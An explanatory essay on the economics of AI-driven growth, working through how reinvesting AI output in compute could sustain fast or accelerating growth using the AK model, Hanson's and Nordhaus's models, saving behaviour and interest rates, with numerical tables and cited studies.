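# Reinvesting AI-generated output in compute: self-financing growth during an economic takeoff

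## How AI output can pay for more AI

In the reinvestment loop, output from AI systems pays for more of the hardware that runs them. AI systems already do some work that people would otherwise do for pay, such as writing software or answering customers, and economists treat this work as a kind of labour, called AI labour here. It runs on compute, the stock of chips and data centres used to train and operate AI systems. When people who earn money from AI labour spend some of that money on more compute, they can run more AI labour, earn more, and buy still more compute.

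In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. Annual output growth in the model rose from 4.3 percent to about 40 percent once machines did most jobs, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Writers on AI call such a jump an economic takeoff. Whether a takeoff could pay for itself depends on how much AI labour earns and where that money goes.

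### Once round the loop

Suppose there are one million AI workers, each able to do one person's job, and the compute for each costs $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu get that figure by taking a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and pricing it on the hardware of the time, so it holds only if AI software is as efficient as the brain. Suppose also that each AI worker produces services worth $50,000 a year after electricity and upkeep, a figure invented for this example.

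In the first year the fleet produces $50 billion of services. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) divides the people who receive income in such an economy into workers, owners of ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and owners of AI labour, and assumes that each group saves a different fraction of its income. In the paper, AI labour resembles labour in production and capital in accumulation. An AI worker does a person's tasks, but its owner collects the pay and can buy more AI labour. For simplicity, this example assumes that the whole $50 billion goes to the owners of the fleet. A real developer would collect less than the full value of the work, because customers keep part of the benefit.

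The owners spend 80 percent on themselves and save 20 percent, or $10 billion. They put all of the savings into compute, which adds about 667,000 AI workers. If a fifth of the fleet's chips wear out or become outdated during the year, the fleet loses 200,000 AI workers. It then starts its second year with roughly 1,467,000, up 47 percent, without any outside funding.

This result depends almost entirely on each AI worker earning $50,000 a year. At $15,000, the new purchases would only replace the worn-out chips, and at $5,000 the fleet would shrink. Even if the first million AI workers earn $50,000 each, the next million might earn less, because there may be less for them to do. Optimists expect AI workers to earn far more than they cost to run. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that a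 chip costing about $2 an hour to run could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it did a knowledge worker's job. It is much harder to say how long that margin would last if many more such chips came into use.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | An amount that exists at one moment | A country owns $70 trillion of buildings, machines and other capital |
| Flow | An amount per period of time | The same country adds $4 trillion of new capital in a year |
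| Saving rate | The fraction of income that people invest rather than consume | Income of $100, investment of $20: 20 percent |
| Depreciation | The fraction of a stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year | Of 1,000 chips, 200 drop out of use: 20 percent |
| Capital share | The fraction of income that goes to owners of capital | $40 of every $100: 40 percent |
| Labour share | The fraction of income that goes to workers as pay | $60 of every $100: 60 percent |
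| Elasticity | The percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay put | 1 percent more machines, 0.3 percent more output: 0.3 |
| Elasticity of substitution | How easily one input replaces another; below one, the scarce input limits output | Wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms use 5 percent more machines per worker: 0.5 |

The $70 trillion is Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for capital in the United States. Dividing it by their labour force figure of 165 million gives about $424,000 per worker.

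Where markets are competitive and doubling every input doubles output, capital's share of income equals the elasticity of output with respect to capital, so economists can estimate the effect of extra machines on output from the income the machines' owners receive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an American labour share of 60 percent. In its most extreme scenario, the share drops to 45 percent by 2030 because AI labour takes over tasks and its earnings go to the owners of capital. The official American measure is already below 60 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, though measures of the labour share differ in the sectors and kinds of pay they cover.

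### Why the loop is weak today

People have reinvested output in machines for centuries without causing an economic takeoff, because the workforce limited growth. A factory owner can use profits to build a second factory but not to create more people, so extra capital goes to a nearly fixed number of workers, and each addition raises output by less than the one before.

The table below gives a numerical example of this. It starts with 100 units of capital, 100 units of output a year and a capital elasticity of 0.3, then doubles the capital repeatedly.

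| Capital | Output, workforce fixed, elasticity of substitution 1 | Output, workforce fixed, elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Output, workforce grows with capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 123 | 118 | 200 |
| 400 | 152 | 129 | 400 |
| 800 | 187 | 136 | 800 |

Saving cannot overcome these diminishing returns. With a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and an elasticity of substitution of one, an economy with 100 units of capital might produce 100 units of output a year, save 20 and lose 5 to depreciation. At 800 units of capital it would save 37 and lose 40, so its capital stops growing before it reaches that level. If the elasticity were 0.5, output could never exceed 143 units a year, however much capital people accumulated.

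In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the present elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. They attribute growth in rich countries to technology that has made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year, with capital growing as a result rather than driving growth.

If an economy could build its own workers, output would keep pace with capital and returns would never fall, as in the table's last column. AI labour moves the world in that direction, but it covers only some tasks, and people still have to do the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these remaining tasks weak links and argues that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of them. This is because, in the formula behind the third column, the limit on output rises most when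 people's tasks already carry little weight in production. If they carry 70 percent of the weight, output cannot exceed 143 however much capital is added, and if they carry 10 percent, the limit is 1,000.

Physical work is the most obvious bottleneck. 80,000 Hours grants that without capable robots, the revenue from one more chip would eventually drop below the chip's cost, once everyone already has a hundred PhD-level advisers checking every small decision. It also argues that most arguments against very fast growth amount to arguments that fully autonomous robotic workers will not arrive. That seems mostly right about full automation, but it applies less to the period before it, which could last a long time, when machines do nearly everything and a few human tasks still limit output.

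### Three patterns of growth

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a 2025 research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, uses a simple example to distinguish patterns of growth. In it, 200 units of inputs produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested. Those 2 units increase the inputs by 1 percent. If output doubles whenever inputs double, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential.

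| Inputs | Output | Reinvested | Growth of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 1% |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 1% |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 1% |

Fast exponential growth works the same way, except that each unit of input produces more output. If each unit produces 3 units of output and a tenth is reinvested as before, the inputs grow 30 percent a year and double in a little over two and a half years, compared with 70 years at 1 percent growth.

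| Inputs | Output | Reinvested | Growth of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 60 | 30% |
| 400 | 1,200 | 120 | 30% |
| 800 | 2,400 | 240 | 30% |

80,000 Hours cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 would produce growth of this size. Thirty percent a year is also the usual threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu count a year as explosive if world output is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash.

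In the remaining pattern, the growth rate keeps rising because each doubling of inputs more than doubles output. In Forethought's example, output quadruples with each doubling. The next table extends this example by one row and adds the year each level arrives if the growth rate rises smoothly with inputs.

| Year | Inputs | Output | Reinvested | Growth of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 2 | 1% |
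| 50 | 400 | 80 | 8 | 2% |
| 75 | 800 | 320 | 32 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 128 | 8% |

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real economy can reach one, and Forethought expects any such acceleration to flatten into an S-curve as growth nears physical limits. But the early rows of the table look like slow exponential growth, so the two are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. The usual reason to expect a rising growth rate is that AI labour might also improve software and chips, so that each round of reinvestment yields more than the last.

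World population is a rough precedent. By Forethought's figures, it took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, 140 years from 800 million to 1.6 billion, and 40 years from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to farm, and the extra food supported more people. As Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, the data for the distant past are weak, so the precedent makes the pattern only somewhat more plausible.

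The terms "explosive growth" and "intelligence explosion" are easy to confuse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Explosive growth at a constant 30 percent a year does not meet that definition, because the level stays finite at every date.

### A whole economy or one company

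Cunningham and colleagues point out that the output in the loop can be a country's gross domestic product (GDP), meaning everything it produces in a year, or the revenue of a single AI firm. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the firm level. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that "revenue funds the next wave of compute". OpenAI's compute, which the company measures by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, with no sign of falling returns.

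Friar takes the match as evidence that compute brings in revenue. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a company that expects more customers orders more compute. Revenue alone also did not pay for the growth. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that price, the 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 would have cost some $53 billion, excluding staff and power, which is more than twice its annualised revenue. OpenAI could still expand because it rents much of its capacity from partners, who finance it. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supporting growth.

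The partners are running short of their own cash too. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the combined capital spending of five of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, more than quadrupled from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time. The company loop is running at present, but it relies on money from lenders and investors.

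A single company can draw on outside resources in ways that the world economy cannot. It can borrow, whereas the world must fund investment from its own saving. It can hire staff and buy chips without moving wages or chip prices much, so the economy's fixed workforce hardly constrains it. It can also grow by taking sales from rivals, which adds nothing to GDP. A firm can therefore triple in size every year in an economy that grows 2 percent, but not for long. Seven more triplings from $20 billion would give OpenAI revenue of about $44 trillion, well above the present GDP of the United States. The limits on the whole economy would constrain the company long before then.

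The next sections cover the growth formula, then saving, wages, the share of value that developers collect, the price of compute and the output per unit of compute. Later sections cover better software and chips, the large simulations, competition between developers and the conclusions.

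## Why a fixed share of output can produce very fast growth

Economists often describe a whole economy's output with one formula:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output in a year, K is the capital stock, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, 0.3 in the examples so far. People invest a fraction s of output each year, and a fraction d of the capital wears out. Capital therefore changes by sY − dK a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

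growth of capital = s(Y/K) − d

The saving rate s cannot exceed 100 percent, so very fast growth requires a high Y/K, the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year.

### Why accumulation alone fades

In the formula, Y/K equals A(L/K)^(1−a). If capital doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, each dollar of capital produces 38 percent less.

In the earlier example of an economy that starts with 100 units of capital and saves 20 percent of its output, capital grows 15 percent in the first year. Growth slows to about 7 percent when the stock reaches 200 units and to less than 3 percent at 400, and it stops at about 725. If people saved 40 percent instead, the stock would stop growing at about 1,950 units. Output would end up about a third higher, but long-run growth would still be zero.

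Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at the models economists use to project world output to 2100. All of them take workforce growth as given, and most do the same for technology, because the loop from output to capital and back is too weak to sustain growth by itself.

### When compute does the work of labour

Now suppose that an AI worker can do any job a person can and needs c dollars of compute. Owners put a fraction f of all capital into AI workers and the rest into ordinary capital. The economy then has fK/c AI workers, and once they far outnumber people, output is roughly

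Y = A × [(1−f)K]^a × [fK/c]^(1−a)

Both brackets contain K, and their exponents add up to one, so output is proportional to K. Everything else on the right-hand side stays the same as capital accumulates. Economists collapse it into a single constant, which they also write as A, and call the result the AK model:

Y = AK

In this version, A is yearly output per dollar of capital, and capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d. The rate no longer falls as the economy grows, because investment now adds workers too.

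Constant growth can still be slow. Suppose that every $4 of capital produces $1 of output a year, so A is 0.25. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 1.25 percent a year, and the economy takes 56 years to double. Even if people saved their entire income, the economy would grow only 20 percent a year.

Suppose instead that $40,000 of compute does $80,000 of work a year, so A is 2. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so let depreciation be 20 percent. With the same saving rate of 25 percent, growth is 0.25 × 2 − 0.20, or 30 percent a year.

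| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if 5% wears out each year | Growth if 20% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 1.25% | −13.75% |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | −7.5% |
| $1 | 20% | 5% |
| $2 | 45% | 30% |
| $4 | 95% | 80% |

AK growth is therefore fast only if capital is very productive. Trammell and Korinek put American GDP at $29 trillion in 2024, or about 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of the $70 trillion of capital mentioned earlier. An AK economy with that ratio, 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation would grow about 5 percent a year, which is high for a rich country but far from explosive.

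Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can reach 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They hold technology and hardware prices fixed, give labour an output elasticity of 0.7 and fit the formula to American data. At a saving rate of 20 percent the limit is $15,000, which is also their estimate of what the hardware for one AI worker costs. At that saving rate, 30 percent growth means each dollar of capital, including AI workers, produces about $1.50 a year. The calculation leaves out depreciation, but they add that if 30 percent of the capital stock wore out each year, people would have to save 40 percent, which agrees with sA − d (0.4 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.3).

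The result is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. The high-end estimate of the brain's computation is ten times Erdil and Besiroglu's central one. At the high-end figure, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and growth would reach 30 percent only if people saved everything they earned. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robots, and an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs on the order of $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would rise from 20 percent to about 83 percent. They expect hardware to get much cheaper and think robots might too, so these figures give more reason to doubt an early takeoff than a later one.

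A less obvious weakness in the formula is that it gives AI workers little other capital. With a labour elasticity of 0.7, owners who put each dollar where it earns most would spend $7 on AI workers for every $3 on other capital. A $15,000 AI worker would then have about $6,400 of buildings, machines and tools, compared with $424,000 for an American worker today. That might be enough for an AI that writes software, but probably not for one that runs a power station. If AI workers needed as much ordinary capital as people do, output per dollar of capital would stay close to today's 40 cents, and growth would stay in single digits however cheap compute became.

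AI workers could be profitable long before they were cheap enough for explosive growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, owners start building machine workers once ordinary capital per person exceeds a/(1−a) times the price of a machine worker. With $424,000 of capital per person and a equal to 0.3, a machine that could do a person's whole job would be worth building at any price below roughly $1 million. That threshold would be somewhat lower if the machine wore out faster than other capital. At prices between $15,000 and the threshold, firms could replace a lot of labour without pushing growth to 30 percent.

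### What a capped share of spending can do

Spending on compute can also grow very fast for a while because its share of output is rising. Suppose a country raises compute spending from 1 percent of output to 25 percent over ten years while output grows 2 percent a year. Compute spending then grows about 41 percent a year. If the share stays at 25 percent after that, spending grows only as fast as output, at 2 percent a year. The stock of compute keeps growing quickly for a few more years and then slows to 2 percent as well.

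The current boom could follow this path. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter that summarises economic research, economists estimate that capital spending by the five largest data-centre operators will rise from roughly $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027, or nearly 70 percent a year. The 2025 figure is about 1.3 percent of a $29 trillion GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries and to things other than AI. At the same pace, spending would reach a quarter of that GDP in about 2031. It could keep growing quickly after that only if AI had sped up growth in the whole economy.

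In an AK economy, investing a capped share of output can produce very fast growth because the investment itself raises output. If a country always spends 25 percent of its output on compute and output grows 30 percent a year, its compute spending also grows 30 percent a year. The cap still limits the growth rate. Davidson points out that the saving rate has to stay below 100 percent, so the growth rate can keep rising only if A, the output per unit of capital, rises too.

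Economists use the term level effect for a one-time rise in output that leaves later growth unchanged. A large enough level effect can look like a takeoff for years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises up to a hundredfold. Moving all the workers into the remaining tenth of the tasks raises output tenfold, and it rises tenfold again because the automated tasks no longer limit it. A hundredfold rise over 17 years amounts to growth of more than 30 percent a year, which stops once the rise is complete.

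The hundredfold figure assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. Even this one-time hundredfold gain would therefore require a long period of investment to build the compute.

### When each doubling of capital more than doubles output

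In the AK model, twice the capital produces twice the output. Suppose instead that Y = K^p, with p above 1 and no depreciation. The growth rate of capital is then g = sK^(p−1), which rises as capital grows. A little calculus shows that 1/g falls by exactly p − 1 every year. When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite, so the date of the blow-up is

T = 1 / ((p − 1) × initial growth rate)

In the Forethought example from the previous section, output quadruples when inputs double, so p is 2. Growth starts at 1 percent, and the formula puts the blow-up after 100 years, as in the table. If growth starts at 30 percent, the blow-up comes after 33 years when p is 1.1 and after 6.7 years when p is 1.5.

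Depreciation brings the date forward if the starting growth rate is the same. An economy that loses 20 percent of its capital a year and still grows 30 percent must be adding 50 percent a year, and this larger rate is the one that accelerates. The dates become about 26 years and 5 years. But if investment at the start is too small to cover the losses, capital shrinks and each remaining unit produces less, which reduces investment further. Davidson notes that output in models of this kind either grows at an accelerating rate or decays towards zero.

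A value of p only slightly above 1 makes little difference at first. If p is 1.1, the growth rate takes about 17 years to double from 30 to 60 percent, and by then the capital stock is about a thousand times its original size. The economy would probably have run short of land, energy or something else long before that. If p is 1.5, the same doubling takes a little over three years, and capital only has to quadruple.

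In Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the blow-up model, output funds both research and machines, and whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Fast growth from cheaper computers

Hanson's 2001 model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* produces fast growth in a different way. Output has an elasticity of 0.25 with respect to labour, 0.5 with respect to ordinary capital and 0.02 with respect to computers. These add up to less than one, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. Hanson chose diminishing returns to rule out growth that accelerates forever. He also assumed that population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year, computer prices halve every two years, and capital never wears out.

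While computers are too expensive to replace people, output grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machine workers become cheap enough to build, growth rises to 45 percent a year and output doubles every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's 40 percent figure is the rate at which computing capacity improves, and they say only that growth reaches that order of magnitude.

Hanson's growth formula makes it possible to see where the speed comes from. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. All growth rates below are in percent:

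before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

When machines replace workers, labour's elasticity of 0.25 shifts to computers, raising their weight from 0.02 to 0.27. The falling price of computers then contributes much more to growth, and the smaller denominator means that reinvestment multiplies every gain by more. Even with every job automated, the "after" formula would give growth of about 4.3 percent (1/0.23) if computer prices stopped falling. In Hanson's model, reinvestment therefore produces fast growth only by amplifying the effect of cheaper computers.

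Hanson also let the saving rate vary. Investors in the model finance every machine that earns the going interest rate, and at 45 percent growth the share of output they invest could exceed half. If customers insisted that people provide some services, and human labour kept a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of 18. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, cutting the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 is enough to make growth accelerate without end. Hanson thought such results too dramatic to rely on and kept to the more conservative version.

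### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek start from a simpler case, in which machines and people can do exactly the same work. Output is then AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and BL is people's contribution. BL stays roughly constant while AK keeps growing, so BL soon stops mattering for the growth rate.

In the earlier, longer version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek compare growth before and after automation, ignoring depreciation and assuming that technology raises each worker's productivity at a steady rate. Before automation, output grows at the smaller of that rate and sA, because the slower-growing input holds back the other. After automation, it grows at the larger of the two. If worker productivity rises 2 percent a year and sA is 30 percent, automation raises growth from 2 percent to 30 percent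 a year with no other new technology.

If A also rises, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion, meaning the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In their example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Their Type II explosion is the finite-time singularity described in the previous section.

Capital can grow quickly as long as machines can make more machines, even if making consumer goods still requires people. Consumption then grows more slowly than the stock of machines. For example, if consumer goods have a capital elasticity of 0.4 and the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows 12 percent. If people are harder to replace in making consumer goods than this example assumes, worker productivity continues to limit consumption. A compute sector could therefore grow explosively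 for some time without making most people's lives much richer.

The standard objection to this argument is that natural resources such as land can't be accumulated. Trammell and Korinek agree that adding a fixed input to an AK model makes growth fade without new technology. But resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and if their share stays at 5 percent, the exponent on capital is 0.95. A tenfold increase in capital then reduces output per dollar of capital by only about 11 percent, so an economy could expand a hundredfold before the difference from AK became large. Technology growth of 1 percent a year would sustain output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent at today's capital share of about a third. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. Trammell and Korinek think resources might eventually limit growth more tightly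 than this assumption implies, though not in the foreseeable future.

### Nordhaus's condition and the evidence so far

Fast growth does not require perfect replacement of people. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied an economy with two inputs, labour and steadily improving information capital such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital. If it is below one, output per person eventually stops growing, however good the computers get. If it is exactly one, output grows at a steady rate. If it stays above one, information capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent, the economy comes to resemble an AK model with a rising A, and growth accelerates. Davidson adds that if technology then stopped improving, growth would continue at sA − d with the final value of A.

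The acceleration can take a long time to show. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years. He dates the "singularity" to the year when growth passes 20 percent, which is about when capital's share of income reaches 80 percent in the simulation. Output in his model never becomes infinite at a finite date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

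Nordhaus then looked for signs of such an economy in American data up to about 2013, using seven tests. Five were negative. For example, productivity and wage growth were not speeding up, and the prices of capital goods were not falling any faster. The other two were positive, since capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising. Extrapolating the rise in capital's share of income, at just under half a percentage point a year, gives a share of 80 percent around 2100. Nordhaus called such projections primitive and was unsure whether the rise had anything to do with computers. Some economists attributed much of it to housing or to measurement errors.

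Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has updated the tests to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. As of July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates 12 indicators and finds no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six are neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Four show mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, show strong evidence. But it compares each indicator with its level around 2010, so a continuing rise counts as evidence of a transformation even if it began long before current AI systems.

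They dropped one of Nordhaus's tests, a rising ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could fall when the test predicts a rise. In an AK economy, capital per unit of output is 1/A, so the ratio falls as machines become more productive.

One direct check on whether machines are building machines is to estimate the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making electronics with no paid human work at any stage. The share is flat or slightly falling. This is fairly good evidence that machines do not yet build machines without people, but weak evidence about the next few years. Trammell and Korinek caution that if AI automates research before production, the usual economic statistics would give very little advance warning.

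## How much of output is saved and invested

The growth rate sA − d depends on the saving rate s, and economists set s in one of two ways. The simpler way is to assume that people always invest the same fraction of their income. Erdil and Besiroglu do this when they calculate how cheap an AI worker must be for explosive growth, and so does Forethought in its numerical examples. Edhan and Hellman also fix the rate, but at a different level for each of three groups of income earners.

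The alternative, used in Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, is to let households choose between consumption now and consumption later. In some models, such as GATE, a large simulation from Epoch AI, a single planner chooses for everyone. The planner in Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, invests 3.3 percent of output in AI by 2100 if AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and 5.1 percent if it sets off something like an industrial revolution. The second figure rises to 12.7 percent if the planner must also keep global warming below 2°C, because avoiding climate damage protects the future returns on AI. Hanson uses both approaches, as do Trammell and Korinek.

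A fixed saving rate is easy to compare with national statistics, but it implies that people would save the same share of output at a 5 percent return as at a 50 percent return. If a model lets people choose how much to save, the rate responds to returns, but the response depends on preferences that economists have trouble measuring.

### The consumption rule

Models with a chosen saving rate usually rely on one formula:

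g = (r − rho) / theta

Here g is the yearly growth rate of a household's consumption, and r is the real interest rate, the return on savings after inflation. Rho measures impatience. If rho is 2 percent, people value a given pleasure next year about 2 percent less than the same pleasure now. Theta measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if theta is 1, and a quarter as much if theta is 2.

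The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent today with the larger sum a household could spend later by saving it. When consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar loses about theta × g of its value each year, and another rho because households are impatient. Saving more is worthwhile as long as r exceeds the sum of these losses, so households move consumption into the future until r = rho + theta × g, which is the same rule rearranged.

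In an AK economy, one more dollar of capital produces A a year and loses d to wear, so r = A − d. The rule then gives

g = (A − d − rho) / theta

Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption, g, in the long run. Since capital grows at sA − d, the saving rate must be s = (g + d)/A. The table below gives this rate for A = 0.6 and depreciation of 10 percent, which make r 50 percent, and rho of 2 percent.

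| Theta | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Growth | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 48% | 97% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24% | 57% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 12% | 37% |
| Fixed saving rate | not used | 5% | 25% |

The machines are identical in every row. Theta divides the whole gap between r and rho, so it affects growth more when the return is high. In an ordinary economy with a real return of 4 percent, raising theta from 1 to 4 lowers growth from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. When the return is 50 percent, the same change lowers growth by 36 percentage points.

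Economists usually set theta between 0.5 and 5, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which gives the range of 1/theta as 0.2 to 2. At a theta of 5, the economy in the table would grow 9.6 percent a year and save 33 percent of output. At 0.5, the formula gives growth of 96 percent and a saving rate of 177 percent, which is impossible. Below a theta of about 0.96, the example has no solution because households would always do better by postponing consumption a little longer. Nobody has observed how a whole population saves when returns are 50 percent, so applying the usual range to a takeoff is a guess.

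### Why richer people might save less

Higher returns encourage people to spend more because they are richer, but also to save more because saving pays better. At a 5 percent return, a household with $1 million of capital, a theta of 2 and no other income earns $50,000 a year and, by the rule, spends $35,000. At 50 percent, it earns $500,000 and spends $260,000. Its spending rises more than sevenfold, but the share of income it saves also rises, from 30 to 48 percent.

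The result is different if the household expects to become rich whether or not it saves. Suppose it expects its income to grow tenfold in ten years, or about 23 percent a year, perhaps because of a government payment. With a theta of 2, an extra dollar in ten years is worth a hundredth of a dollar now, before counting impatience. The household would need a return of about 48 percent to be willing to save, and at 3 percent it would rather borrow. Saving could therefore fall in the years just before a takeoff, when developers need money for compute that does not yet earn a return, and recover once returns are high.

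### What countries have managed

Past investment booms give a rough idea of which saving rates in the table are realistic. China put about 45 percent of its output into fixed capital in the early 2010s, roughly the most any large economy has sustained. Singapore reached a similar share in the mid-1980s. Japan in the early 1970s and South Korea in the early 1990s peaked between 35 and 40 percent. The world invests a little over a quarter of its output.

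The 37 percent saving rate for a theta of 4 is therefore high but has precedents. The 57 percent rate for a theta of 2 is higher than in any of these booms, and 97 percent is hard to imagine in any society that still has to feed and house people. With a saving rate of 45 percent, the economy in the table would grow 17 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would take a saving rate of 67 percent or, at the 45 percent rate, machines about 50 percent more productive (A of 0.89 instead of 0.6).

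These booms are imperfect evidence of how much people would freely choose to save. Singapore's government, for example, required workers and employers to pay a large part of wages into a state savings fund. Returns during the booms were also much lower than 50 percent, and people might save more at a return that high. But the whole economy would probably save far more than 45 percent only if AI owners were richer than the average citizen of these countries or much less inclined to spend.

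### Can lower saving stop an explosion?

Trammell and Korinek consider whether people could stop growth from accelerating by saving less. In their example, machines replace workers completely, and A rises by a constant percentage each year. They leave out depreciation, so the interest rate equals A. The consumption rule then implies that the growth rate of consumption rises without limit. Consumption can't grow faster than output for long, so output growth must rise too.

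The next table applies this to the economy with a theta of 4, assuming A rises 5 percent a year and so doubles about every 14 years.

| Year | A | Growth of consumption | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 12% | 37% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 27% | 31% |
| 28 | 2.4 | 57% | 28% |
| 42 | 4.8 | 117% | 26% |

The saving rate falls towards 25 percent (1/theta) but not below it, while each dollar saved buys increasingly productive machines. These rates apply if people treat each level of A as permanent. People who foresaw the rise in A would save less, but their consumption would still grow at the rates in the table.

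Trammell and Korinek note that the argument fails if theta itself rises fast enough as people consume more. Holding growth at 12 percent in the table would require theta to rise from 4 to 9, then 19, then 39. At a theta of 39, a household whose consumption rose by a tenth would value an extra dollar about 98 percent less, which means it already has practically everything it wants. That could be true by then, since consumption would have grown about 150-fold. But people also save to gain power or leave money to their children, and new products create new wants. In Maresca's model, households save partly because each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives.

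The argument also depends on A continuing to rise. If A stayed at 0.6, growth would never accelerate, and whether it was 12 percent or 48 percent would depend on theta. If scarce human work or raw materials held down the return on machines, the interest rate and growth would both stop climbing. Low saving can therefore greatly slow an AK economy, but it can't prevent an explosion that rising productivity would otherwise cause.

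Another assumption is that savers receive the full return. If the government taxed away half of it and spent the revenue on consumption, each row of the table would come roughly one doubling of A, or 14 years, later. To stop the acceleration, the tax would have to keep rising towards 100 percent.

The weakest assumption is probably that the rule describes the whole economy, since it describes people who live forever or who care about their heirs as much as themselves. Trammell and Korinek mention several papers in which retirees hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon. If those retirees sold their machines and left nothing to their heirs, younger people would have to buy the machines out of their wages, and the loop could stall however productive the machines were.

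### What interest rates should do

The consumption rule also helps check whether investors expect a takeoff. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more. Real interest rates then have to rise until r = rho + theta × g. In an example from Chow and colleagues, where rho is 1 percent and theta is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. An expected catastrophe would also push rates up, since people who might not survive have less reason to save.

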